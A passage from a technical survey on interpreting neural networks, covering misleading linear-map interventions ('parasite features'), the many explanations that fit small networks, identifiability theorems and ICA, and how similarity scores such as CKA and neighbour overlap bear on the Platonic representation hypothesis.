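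Testing on new cases seems a better safeguard, because it distinguished the trained model from the untrained one when the names changed. But it isn't enough on its own, since a linear map can generalize well and still describe something the network doesn't do.

### Linear maps can be misled too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment. A model handles singular and plural verbs correctly, and someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The neuron can't change the model's behaviour, yet a linear map can now make it look as if gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

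For example, suppose the new neuron has the value −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and both subjects have the value −0.5 along the direction for number, where positive values lead to a plural verb. A researcher takes the diagonal between these two directions and replaces the coordinate of "the man" along it with that of "the woman". The two coordinates differ only because the subjects differ in gender, but the swap raises the values for both gender and number by 1. The change in gender has no effect, because nothing reads that neuron, but number rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and the model writes "the man are".

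The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, but the model doesn't have to connect the two. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction, an invertible linear map can always join the two directions. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can too. They also trained a map that made gender control verb number in a real one-billion-parameter model, without adding a neuron.

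The carry in addition is a more plausible variable than that rule about gender, and it had been proposed as a target in an interpretability benchmark. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, rotations did not find the carry, but a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation seemed to. The map used two dimensions of the activations, and swapping values within them changed the tens digit as the school method of addition predicts. Sutter and colleagues then deleted both dimensions.

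| Condition | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 99.1% |
| The two dimensions of the supposed carry deleted | 98.8% |
| Two random dimensions deleted, average of ten trials | 99.12% |

The model could evidently add almost as well without them. This is strong evidence that it didn't rely on the supposed carry, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The model may also hold the carry elsewhere in a non-linear form.

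A second warning sign was that, in both parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that steered the output. For the real rule, where the subject's number determines the verb, the two directions could be lined up. Swap accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

Even when a network is small enough to search completely, it can be unclear whether an abstraction has been read from it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They counted the explanations that pass the standard tests. Two explanations are incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

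One approach looks for a circuit, a part of the network that does the job by itself, and then interprets its neurons as logic gates. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, which had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, for a total of 45,543. The other approach starts from an algorithm and looks for places in the network where swaps always succeed. The researchers tried only two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true, while the other checks separately for "A without B" and "B without A". They found 159 placements where swaps always succeeded, including some for each algorithm.

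As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had only one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

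These are toy networks, and a full count is impossible for a large language model. The result with several gates suggests that richer tasks may rule out more explanations. But the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. The definitions also allow several answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the maps between a given network and a given abstract model are not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions need not show where in the network each variable is.

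### When several explanations will do

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique. If it lets people predict and control a network, they can use it even though other explanations would work as well. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

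The comparison holds only as long as the rival explanations agree about the result of whatever someone plans to do. Two circuits for XOR give the same output for every input, but they can imply different results if someone disables a neuron that belongs to only one of them. In the addition example, the two dimensions that the map found cleanly separate sums that involve a carry from sums that don't, so they can be used to detect a carry. They can also be used to change the tens digit. But deleting them would do almost nothing to stop the model from carrying.

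## If two networks make the same predictions, how far must their internals agree?

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different weights and activations. Some differences are trivial, such as the order of the neurons, but others change what a researcher finds inside the network. Under certain assumptions, networks that make the same predictions must have activations that agree up to a linear map, and stronger assumptions also determine the axes.

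### Changes that the next layer undoes

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten neurons therefore has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

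Linear layers allow much larger changes. Suppose the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The new output is

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

which equals the old one, but the hidden activations are now Qh. They may be a rotated, stretched or sheared version of the original, and the 45-degree rotation between networks A and B in the first section is one case. A ReLU between the layers rules out most of these changes, because it acts on each neuron separately. The main pathway of a transformer has no ReLU, so rotations are more plausible there. However, Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, points out that transformers usually multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor before a layer reads the activations, so only some rotations remain exact symmetries.

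Later layers can also ignore part of what they receive, as with the gender neuron in the previous section, which had no outgoing connections. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) turns this into a general test. Predictions determine a property of a representation only if the property is the same for every permitted way of splitting the predictor into a representation and a readout. So predictions alone can't establish that a representation is compressed, or that it leaves out a person's gender, unless something forbids unused information.

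### What keeps a hidden layer from varying freely?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal set of weights for a linear network with one hidden layer. In one example, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose weights that make the hidden representations of the items, plotted as points, form a picture of an elephant. The network still solves the task perfectly, but the distances between items in the hidden layer now reflect the elephant instead of the hierarchy.

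Some optimal solutions allow much less variation in the hidden representation. If the weights are as small as possible overall, the training data determine the representation up to rotations and reflections, which preserve the similarity between every pair of items. The same is true if the combined size of the hidden activations and output weights is as small as possible.

Braun and colleagues then found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards these solutions, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. The hidden activations multiply any noise in the output weights, and the output weights multiply any noise in the input weights, so a robust network has to keep both the hidden activations and the output weights small.

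They found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without altering its predicted label for any training image. Networks trained from small initial weights, however, had representations that reflected the digit classes. This agreement comes from how training selects among solutions, since other representations can produce the same predictions.

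Conversely, networks with closely matching internals can behave differently. Han damaged language models, then trained them to match the activations of the originals. The retrained models scored about 0.99 out of 1 on a similarity measure that ignores rotations, but their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the originals'. Training on the originals' outputs instead brought perplexity to within about 1 percent of the originals', without making the activations any more similar.

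### Equal predictions and the last hidden layer

In language models and many image classifiers, the last hidden layer turns an input x into a vector f(x). The network also has a vector g(y) for each possible label or next token y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that if two models in a large family of this kind give the same probabilities for every input, their functions f differ only by a linear map. The weights that compute f need not be related in this way.

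*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem for two networks whose last hidden layers, f and f′, both have M dimensions. If the networks give every label the same probability on every input x, and one of them meets a diversity condition, then f(x) = Af′(x) for some invertible matrix A.

The diversity condition requires that the differences between the label vectors span all M dimensions, and that the differences between the vectors f(x) do too. If all the label vectors lay in one plane, the part of f(x) perpendicular to the plane wouldn't affect the predictions and could be anything. The condition requires at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and fewer than 2,000 dimensions.

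The proof takes only a few steps. Choose a reference label y₀. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), so this product must be the same in both networks. Now choose M labels whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent in the first network, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. With L′ for the same labels in the second network,

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x).

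The theorem implies that if a weighted sum of f gives the value of a concept, some weighted sum of f′ gives exactly the same value. A linear probe trained on labelled examples can therefore read the same concepts from both networks. But A may stretch and shear as well as rotate, so the networks' predictions don't determine whether a concept has its own neuron, or whether the directions for two concepts are perpendicular.

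### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that making nearly the same predictions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, does not guarantee that the networks' internals agree nearly linearly.

The construction starts with a network in which the inputs for each label form a cluster near that label's vector. A second network has the same clusters in a different order, each still near its own label vector. Both networks give the correct label the highest probability and disagree only about the other labels. As the label vectors get longer, the other labels lose almost all their probability in both networks, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero even though the clusters stay where they are.

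| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Linear similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The similarity score is the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when each representation is a linear function of the other and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with only two dimensions in the last hidden layer. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55. The KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, which is large enough that the example shows only that equally good networks can differ inside, not that networks with nearly identical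 predictions can. Two dimensions also all but force the ten clusters into a circle, where their order matters more than it would in a larger space.

KL divergence gives very little weight to unlikely labels. If one network gives a label a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, this adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence, although the log-probabilities differ by 6.9. This is a problem because the theorem relates the two representations through the log-probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues therefore proposed a distance based on how much the difference in rescaled log-probabilities varies across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the layer. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00065 for a layer of 768 dimensions.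 The distances between their image classifiers were too large for the bound to be informative.

A simpler repair came a year later, when Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used the logits, which are the log-probabilities minus their average over all labels. The squared logit distance is the average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖², where u and u′ are the two networks' logits. They proved that

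linear similarity ≥ 1 − (squared logit distance)/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the first network's logits along the weakest of their M directions. KL divergence can also give a guarantee if no label's probability ever falls below some τ, but the squared logit distance may then be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

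The follow-up paper also tested distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On a small synthetic task, students that minimized KL divergence had a linear similarity of 0.58 to their teachers, compared with 0.999 for students that matched logits, although all of them were about 99.9 percent accurate. On images of birds, a linear reader could identify the attribute that varied between pictures, such as the colour of the crest, from the teacher's last hidden layer. With the KL students, its accuracy was barely above the 3 percent expected from chance, while with the better logit students it was within 17 percentage points of its accuracy with the teacher. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the distance, because on both tasks the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence.

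### The same on every run, or correct?

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "identifiable". A representation is *statistically identifiable* if every optimal training run produces the same representation, up to a stated set of simple transformations and an error ε. It is *structurally identifiable* if every such run recovers the factors that generated the data, again up to simple transformations and an error.

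The slope of a straight line fitted to curved data is statistically identifiable, because everyone who fits the line with enough data gets the same slope. But the process that generated the data isn't linear. In the same way, two networks could agree perfectly on features that don't match any separate factors in the world.

Statistical identifiability is thus a form of convergence, and the linear theorem is an example for the last hidden layer. Nelson and colleagues extend it to middle layers. They treat everything up to the chosen layer as an encoder and everything after it as a decoder, and make three main assumptions:

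- Every optimal run computes the same outputs.
- The decoder is smooth and never maps two different activations to the same output.
- The decoder nearly preserves distances, so that it stretches or shrinks the gap between nearby activations by a factor of at most 1 + L.

The activations must also fill a convex region, meaning one without holes or dents. Under these conditions, the middle layers of two runs agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

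ε = c√(2L + L²) · Δ,

where Δ is the greatest distance between two activations and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

This is because we can map an activation in the first network through its decoder to the output, then backwards through the second decoder to the matching activation in the second network. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the combined map changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that nearly preserves distances must be close to a rigid motion. In a linear network, Q could be chosen freely, which allowed any amount of stretching, but the third assumption rules this out.

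However, the constant c is large. In three dimensions it is about 18.8, so the guaranteed error is smaller than the whole spread of the activations only if L is below about 0.0014, which requires the decoder to preserve distances to within about 0.14 percent. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about distances is hard to test, though they argue that common training techniques push networks towards it. The second assumption is also demanding, because it excludes any network whose later layers discard information. For language models, if we take the last hidden layer as the output, the linear theorem allows that layer to stretch between runs, which adds to the error in the middle layers.

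### Finding the axes with independent component analysis

Even a guarantee that two networks' internals match exactly up to rotation doesn't determine the basis. Independent component analysis (ICA), an old statistical method, can sometimes find the basis without labels. It first *whitens* the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. It then searches for the rotation that makes the distribution of values along each axis as non-Gaussian as possible.

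Suppose that two independent factors s and t both have mean 0 and variance 1. If both are Gaussian, their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s² + t²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. The rotated coordinates are also independent Gaussians, so no amount of data is enough to identify the original axes.

Suppose instead that s and t are each −1 or +1 with equal probability. The points (s, t) are the four corners of a square. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (s − t)/√2 and (s + t)/√2, and the corners lie on the new axes. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because whenever one is zero the other is not.

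ICA can detect this with excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a whitened coordinate minus 3. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian. For the coordinate at angle θ from the s axis, this value is −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

| Angle from the s axis | Two Gaussian factors | Two ±1 factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −2 |
| 22.5° | 0 | −1.5 |
| 45° | 0 | −1 |
| 67.5° | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90° | 0 | −2 |

The values furthest from zero are at 0 and 90 degrees, which are the original axes. ICA can't determine which axis is s and which is t, or which end of an axis is positive, but these ambiguities are harmless. ICA also works if only one factor is Gaussian, because once it has found the non-Gaussian factor's axis, the Gaussian factor's axis must be perpendicular to it. In 1994, Pierre Comon proved the general condition that at most one of the independent factors may be Gaussian.

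Nelson and colleagues prove that if two representations match up to a linear map with a small error, then after ICA they match up to the order and signs of their axes, also with a small error, provided that ICA finds a clear best rotation. This holds even if the underlying factors aren't independent, but then ICA may return the same wrong factors on every run. For example, if fast gears tend to be hot, speed and temperature are correlated, and ICA after whitening can't recover both because its outputs are always uncorrelated.

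Nelson and colleagues need more assumptions for structural identifiability. Independent, non-Gaussian factors must generate the data through a smooth process that nearly preserves distances, and the network must reconstruct its inputs perfectly. A white square that slides across a black image fits the distance condition, since each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. It fits less well if the square also changes size, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one.

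### How well does this work on trained networks?

Nelson and colleagues first trained pairs of small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits. As the theory predicts, the two networks in a pair agreed more closely when their decoders distorted distances less. But decoders that distorted distances less also reconstructed the digits less accurately.

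They also compared pairs of larger networks that had the same architecture but were trained separately. The comparison included masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their inputs. The table shows the average mismatch after each kind of alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations.

| Pair of networks | Reordering and sign changes | ICA first, then reordering | Best rigid map | Best linear map |
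|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Finding the best rigid or linear map requires knowing which activations in the two networks come from the same input. ICA works on each network separately but still closes 25 to 59 percent of the gap between simple reordering and the best rigid map. It helps least with the language model.

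These figures probably overstate the agreement. They come from the networks' own training data, and the largest distance in a representation can be much greater than a typical one. For the masked autoencoders, the best linear map also has less than half the error of the best rigid map, which suggests considerable stretching between the two networks. The comparison used only the last hidden layers of the language model and the image classifier, so it didn't test the bound on a language model's middle layers.

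Tests of structural identifiability used images with known factors, such as the colour of an object or the position of a light. A modularity score measures how far each learned coordinate encodes only one factor. Averaged over four datasets, ICA raised the score of ordinary autoencoders from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three specialized methods scored 0.59. On the only dataset of real photographs, which show a robot arm, ICA raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44, while one of the specialized methods reached 0.51.

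A test on microscope images of cells gives better evidence that the choice of axes matters in real data. Nelson and colleagues whitened the activations, then rotated them either with ICA or at random. Both rotations preserve all the information. A classifier built from decision trees, which test one coordinate at a time, then had to tell cells with a disrupted gene from normal ones in batches it had not seen. For each of six genes, it did better with ICA, by 0.023 to 0.043 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1. The ICA axes were evidently more useful than random ones, though this doesn't prove that each corresponds to a single biological factor.

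Language models also have the non-Gaussian structure that ICA needs. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Values along the ICA directions were far from Gaussian, while values along random directions were close to Gaussian. Annotators labeled 127 of 150 randomly chosen ICA directions with high confidence. One direction responded to the word "after" and another to the language of video games.

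But ICA found a stable answer in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers when run on unprocessed activations with the standard convergence test. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by rescaling each activation vector to the same length and accepting a layer once 95 percent of its directions had settled. In some layers they also had to search for fewer directions. The guarantee about axes depends on there being a clear best rotation, so we can't assume it holds in a large model.

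### How much of the basis remains open?

The freedom that remains depends on what one is willing to assume about the network and the data.

| Assumptions | What can still differ between two networks |
|---|---|
| Equal predictions only | Anything that later layers can undo or ignore |
| Equal predictions and the diversity condition, for the last hidden layer | An invertible linear map |
| Equal outputs and a decoder that loses nothing and nearly preserves distances, for a middle layer | A rotation, a reflection and a shift, plus some error |
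| Either of the previous two cases, with a clear best rotation for ICA | The order and signs of the axes, plus some error |

As in the gear example, someone with labels for a concept can find it without knowing the linear map. Someone without labels needs ICA or another method to choose the axes. To conclude that those axes match separate factors in the world, they also need the assumptions about how the data arose, which nobody can check by comparing networks, and a layer with at least as many dimensions as there are factors. Under superposition, the layer typically has fewer.

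## What do measured similarities between networks show?

An image model and a language model take different inputs and make different kinds of predictions, so the theorems in the previous section don't apply to them. Researchers can still compare how the two networks arrange matched inputs, such as photographs and their captions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate about such comparisons by proposing that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares images and text to the shadows on the wall in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all that the prisoners see of the world.

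Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that in an idealized world where every event has exactly one image and one description, certain learners end up with the same inner products between events whether they see the images or the descriptions. Real captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no photograph conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech".

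### Two similarity scores

*Neighbour overlap* measures how far two networks agree about which inputs are close together. Let N(i) be the k inputs whose activations are nearest to those of input i in one network, and let N′(i) be the same for the other network. The score is the average over all n inputs of

|N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

It is 1 if all the neighbourhoods match, and about k/(n − 1) if the two networks are unrelated.

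*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, uses every pair of inputs. First shift each network's activations so that their average is zero. Let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product between the activations for inputs i and j in one network, and Lᵢⱼ the inner product in the other. Then

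CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of inner products, treated as long vectors.

Consider three networks with two neurons each, and four inputs.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (6, 5) | (5, 6) | (30, 5) |
| Dog | (6, −5) | (5, −6) | (30, −5) |
| Car | (−6, 5) | (−5, 6) | (−30, 5) |
| Truck | (−6, −5) | (−5, −6) | (−30, −5) |

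In network 1, the cat is 10 units from the dog and 12 from the car, so its nearest neighbour is the dog. In network 2 these distances are swapped, so its nearest neighbour is the car. The nearest neighbours of the other three inputs change in the same way, so with k = 1 the overlap between networks 1 and 2 is 0. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in networks 1 and 3, so their overlap is 1.

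For CKA, the inner products of the cat with the cat, dog, car and truck are 61, 11, −11 and −61 in network 1, and 61, −11, 11 and −61 in network 2. The other inputs contribute the same amounts, so one row is enough:

CKA = (61² − 11² − 11² + 61²) / (61² + 11² + 11² + 61²) = 7200/7684 ≈ 0.94.

The same calculation for networks 1 and 3 gives 0.84. Network 1 is therefore more similar to network 2 by CKA, but more similar to network 3 by neighbour overlap.

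The three networks' representations form the same rectangle, stretched by different amounts. A linear reader can recover the same information from each, yet their neighbour overlap ranges from 0 to 1. A low overlap score therefore doesn't prove that two networks lack a shared abstraction.

### How much of the similarity is chance?

Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, measuring what share of each item's 10 nearest neighbours two models had in common. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods overlapped with those of the image models. The highest scores were about 0.16, compared with 0.01 by chance, so the models shared one or two neighbours out of ten. They left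 open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. CKA had shown only a very weak trend, but they considered it too strict for their purpose because it also counts the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out two ways larger models can get higher scores by chance. First, greater width can raise the score, because CKA between unrelated activations grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Small samples also raise CKA by chance, as in the four-input example, where randomly re-pairing the inputs of networks 1 and 2 gives an average CKA of 0.65. Second, deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the highest of their scores tends to be higher even if there is no real similarity.

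To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and again took the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeated this many times and found the threshold c that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceeded. A raw score s then becomes

(s − c)/(1 − c),

or zero if s is below c. For example, a CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, while an overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

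Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models matched in which inputs were nearby, but not in how far away those inputs were. The researchers therefore proposed the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared overall geometry.

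### Does the agreement extend to fine detail?

With only 1,024 pictures, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Two networks may both place a car near another car because the set contains nothing more similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. An image network might then find a car in the same pose, while a language network finds a caption about the same model of car.

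| Inputs searched | Overlap of nearest neighbour | Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Two image models or two language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets, so a harder test alone doesn't explain the drop. The overlap between image and language models also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the number of inputs. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

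On photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, longer captions increased the agreement between image and language models only up to about 100 to 250 words. This agreement remained lower than the agreement between different image models.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend that Huh and colleagues found continues in newer language models. It partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction and everyday common sense, but levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge. A model's size may matter less than its training method. The 2026 paper *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than language models 660 times larger that were trained to predict the next token.

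### Relations or distances?

Gröger and colleagues compared a local score that ignores exact distances with global scores that depend on them, so their scores differed in two ways. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two differences by using a global score that ignores exact distances. Each network's inputs are connected by a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. After calibration, this score exceeded chance for all 204 pairs of models, and it generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

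They then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well. If a link has length d in one network and d′ in the other, after rescaling, it counts with weight

exp(−|log d − log d′|/τ).

With τ = 1, both scores kept more than 80 percent of their original value, but with τ = 0.01 they kept about 6 percent. A stricter requirement always lowers the score, and at τ = 0.01 a 1 percent difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.37. Stronger evidence is that the trend with model size flattened as the requirement became stricter, for both neighbours and spanning trees.

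### Are these studies measuring the same thing?

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies seem to conflict partly because they use criteria of different strength. If two networks agree on all distances, they must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every input's nearest neighbours. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, Networks 1 and 3 put all six distances between the four inputs in the same order, but their CKA is only 0.84. The order of all distances also determines the spanning tree, but trees and neighbourhoods don't determine each other. The paper describes what two networks share as the set of criteria they meet, and calls this account the *lattice representation hypothesis*, after the mathematical structure that such criteria form.

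They use this ordering to reinterpret each of the 2026 results. As Koepke and colleagues added inputs, each input's 10 nearest neighbours lay closer to it, so the same score tested finer detail. Shi, Han and colleagues found a similar fall when they enlarged a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384. The median overlap between image and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap hardly changed for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting weights. This supports Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that image and language models differ in their details, but the falling score doesn't mean that the broad agreement found on small sets disappears.

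The spanning trees capture less global structure than they seem to. When no two distances are equal, the link from each input to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree. These links made up about 88 percent of the links that the image and language models shared. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but Shi, Han and colleagues found no clear trend with model size.

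They object mainly to Gröger and colleagues' calibration. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because it depends on how many directions the activations vary along. The highest shuffled score therefore tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the real pictures and captions match best. If that chance level grows quickly with model size, the calibration can remove or even reverse a trend.

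In LLaMA-1, a family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. In the Pythia family, where CKA grew faster than its chance level, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi, Han and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence for a trend is limited, since two of the families had only three sizes each. In a third family, a different way of rescaling the activations reversed the trends of both CKA and neighbour overlap.

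*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, another 2026 paper, notes that a measured similarity depends on the test data as well as the networks, and that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to.

### What a perfect score would leave open

All of these scores depend only on distances or inner products between inputs, and a rotation leaves both unchanged. Let X be a table with one row of activations per input. Rotating the activations replaces X with XQ, where QQᵀ = I, and the inner products become

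(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to have this property, partly because merely reordering a layer's neurons shouldn't make it count as different.

A network and a rotated copy of it therefore get a perfect score on both measures, even though a concept carried by one neuron in the original may be spread over several in the copy, as with the gear networks in the first section. You can't tell from the score which direction carries which concept.

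A perfect score doesn't even show that a concept has a direction. Suppose the concept is true of the cat and the truck but false of the dog and the car. In network 1, the cat and the truck are exactly opposite each other, and so are the dog and the car. Any weighted sum of the two neurons therefore averages zero over each group, so no linear reader can separate them. Two copies of network 1 would still have a perfect score. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about, and that a stronger hypothesis may require examining how networks use their representations in tasks.

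A perfect CKA would mean that, on the tested inputs, the two networks' activations match up to a rotation or reflection, a shift and an overall change of scale. Anyone who knew this map could transfer linear readers between the networks. Perfect neighbour overlap would support a weaker conclusion, that the two networks would give the same answers if someone labelled the inputs and classified each one by a vote among its nearest neighbours. The overlaps measured between image and language models are far too low for that, and mainly support the claim that these models group things into similar broad categories.

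### Testing for shared directions

Testing whether networks share features that people can locate one by one requires comparing particular neurons or directions. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) uses a score that matches individual neurons across networks, so rotating the activations changes the score. Across a range of architectures and training data, neurons matched better than chance would predict. This suggests that the choice of axes is not completely arbitrary, but it doesn't show that any given concept has its own neuron.

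Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared directions labeled with words. For each word, they found the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. The CKA between the word directions of different families of language models rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. They also fitted a rotation between two models' directions for some of the words and tested it on others.

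In one test, researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and used a rotation to map it into the activation space of Qwen3-VL-2B, which also processes images. When they added the rotated direction to Qwen's activations for a photograph of a dog, Qwen answered "elephant". Between language models, rotated directions had 92 percent of the steering effect of directions transferred with the best linear map.

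This is much more specific evidence than a similarity score, because it links a named direction in one model to a predictable effect in another. But it covers only concepts that have a suitable word. Also, a direction that steers a model's output isn't necessarily the one in which the model stores the concept, as the parasite features in an earlier section showed.

To test for shared features that have no names, researchers would have to find candidate directions in each network separately and pair them using one set of inputs. They could then check on new inputs whether the paired directions respond to the same things and whether changing them has the same effects. They would also need a baseline in which they randomly rotate one network's candidate directions before pairing them. If the rotated directions match just as well, the test has found a shared space but no shared features within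 it.

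## How does superposition make a shared abstraction hard to read?

A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference because a reader aimed at one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input.

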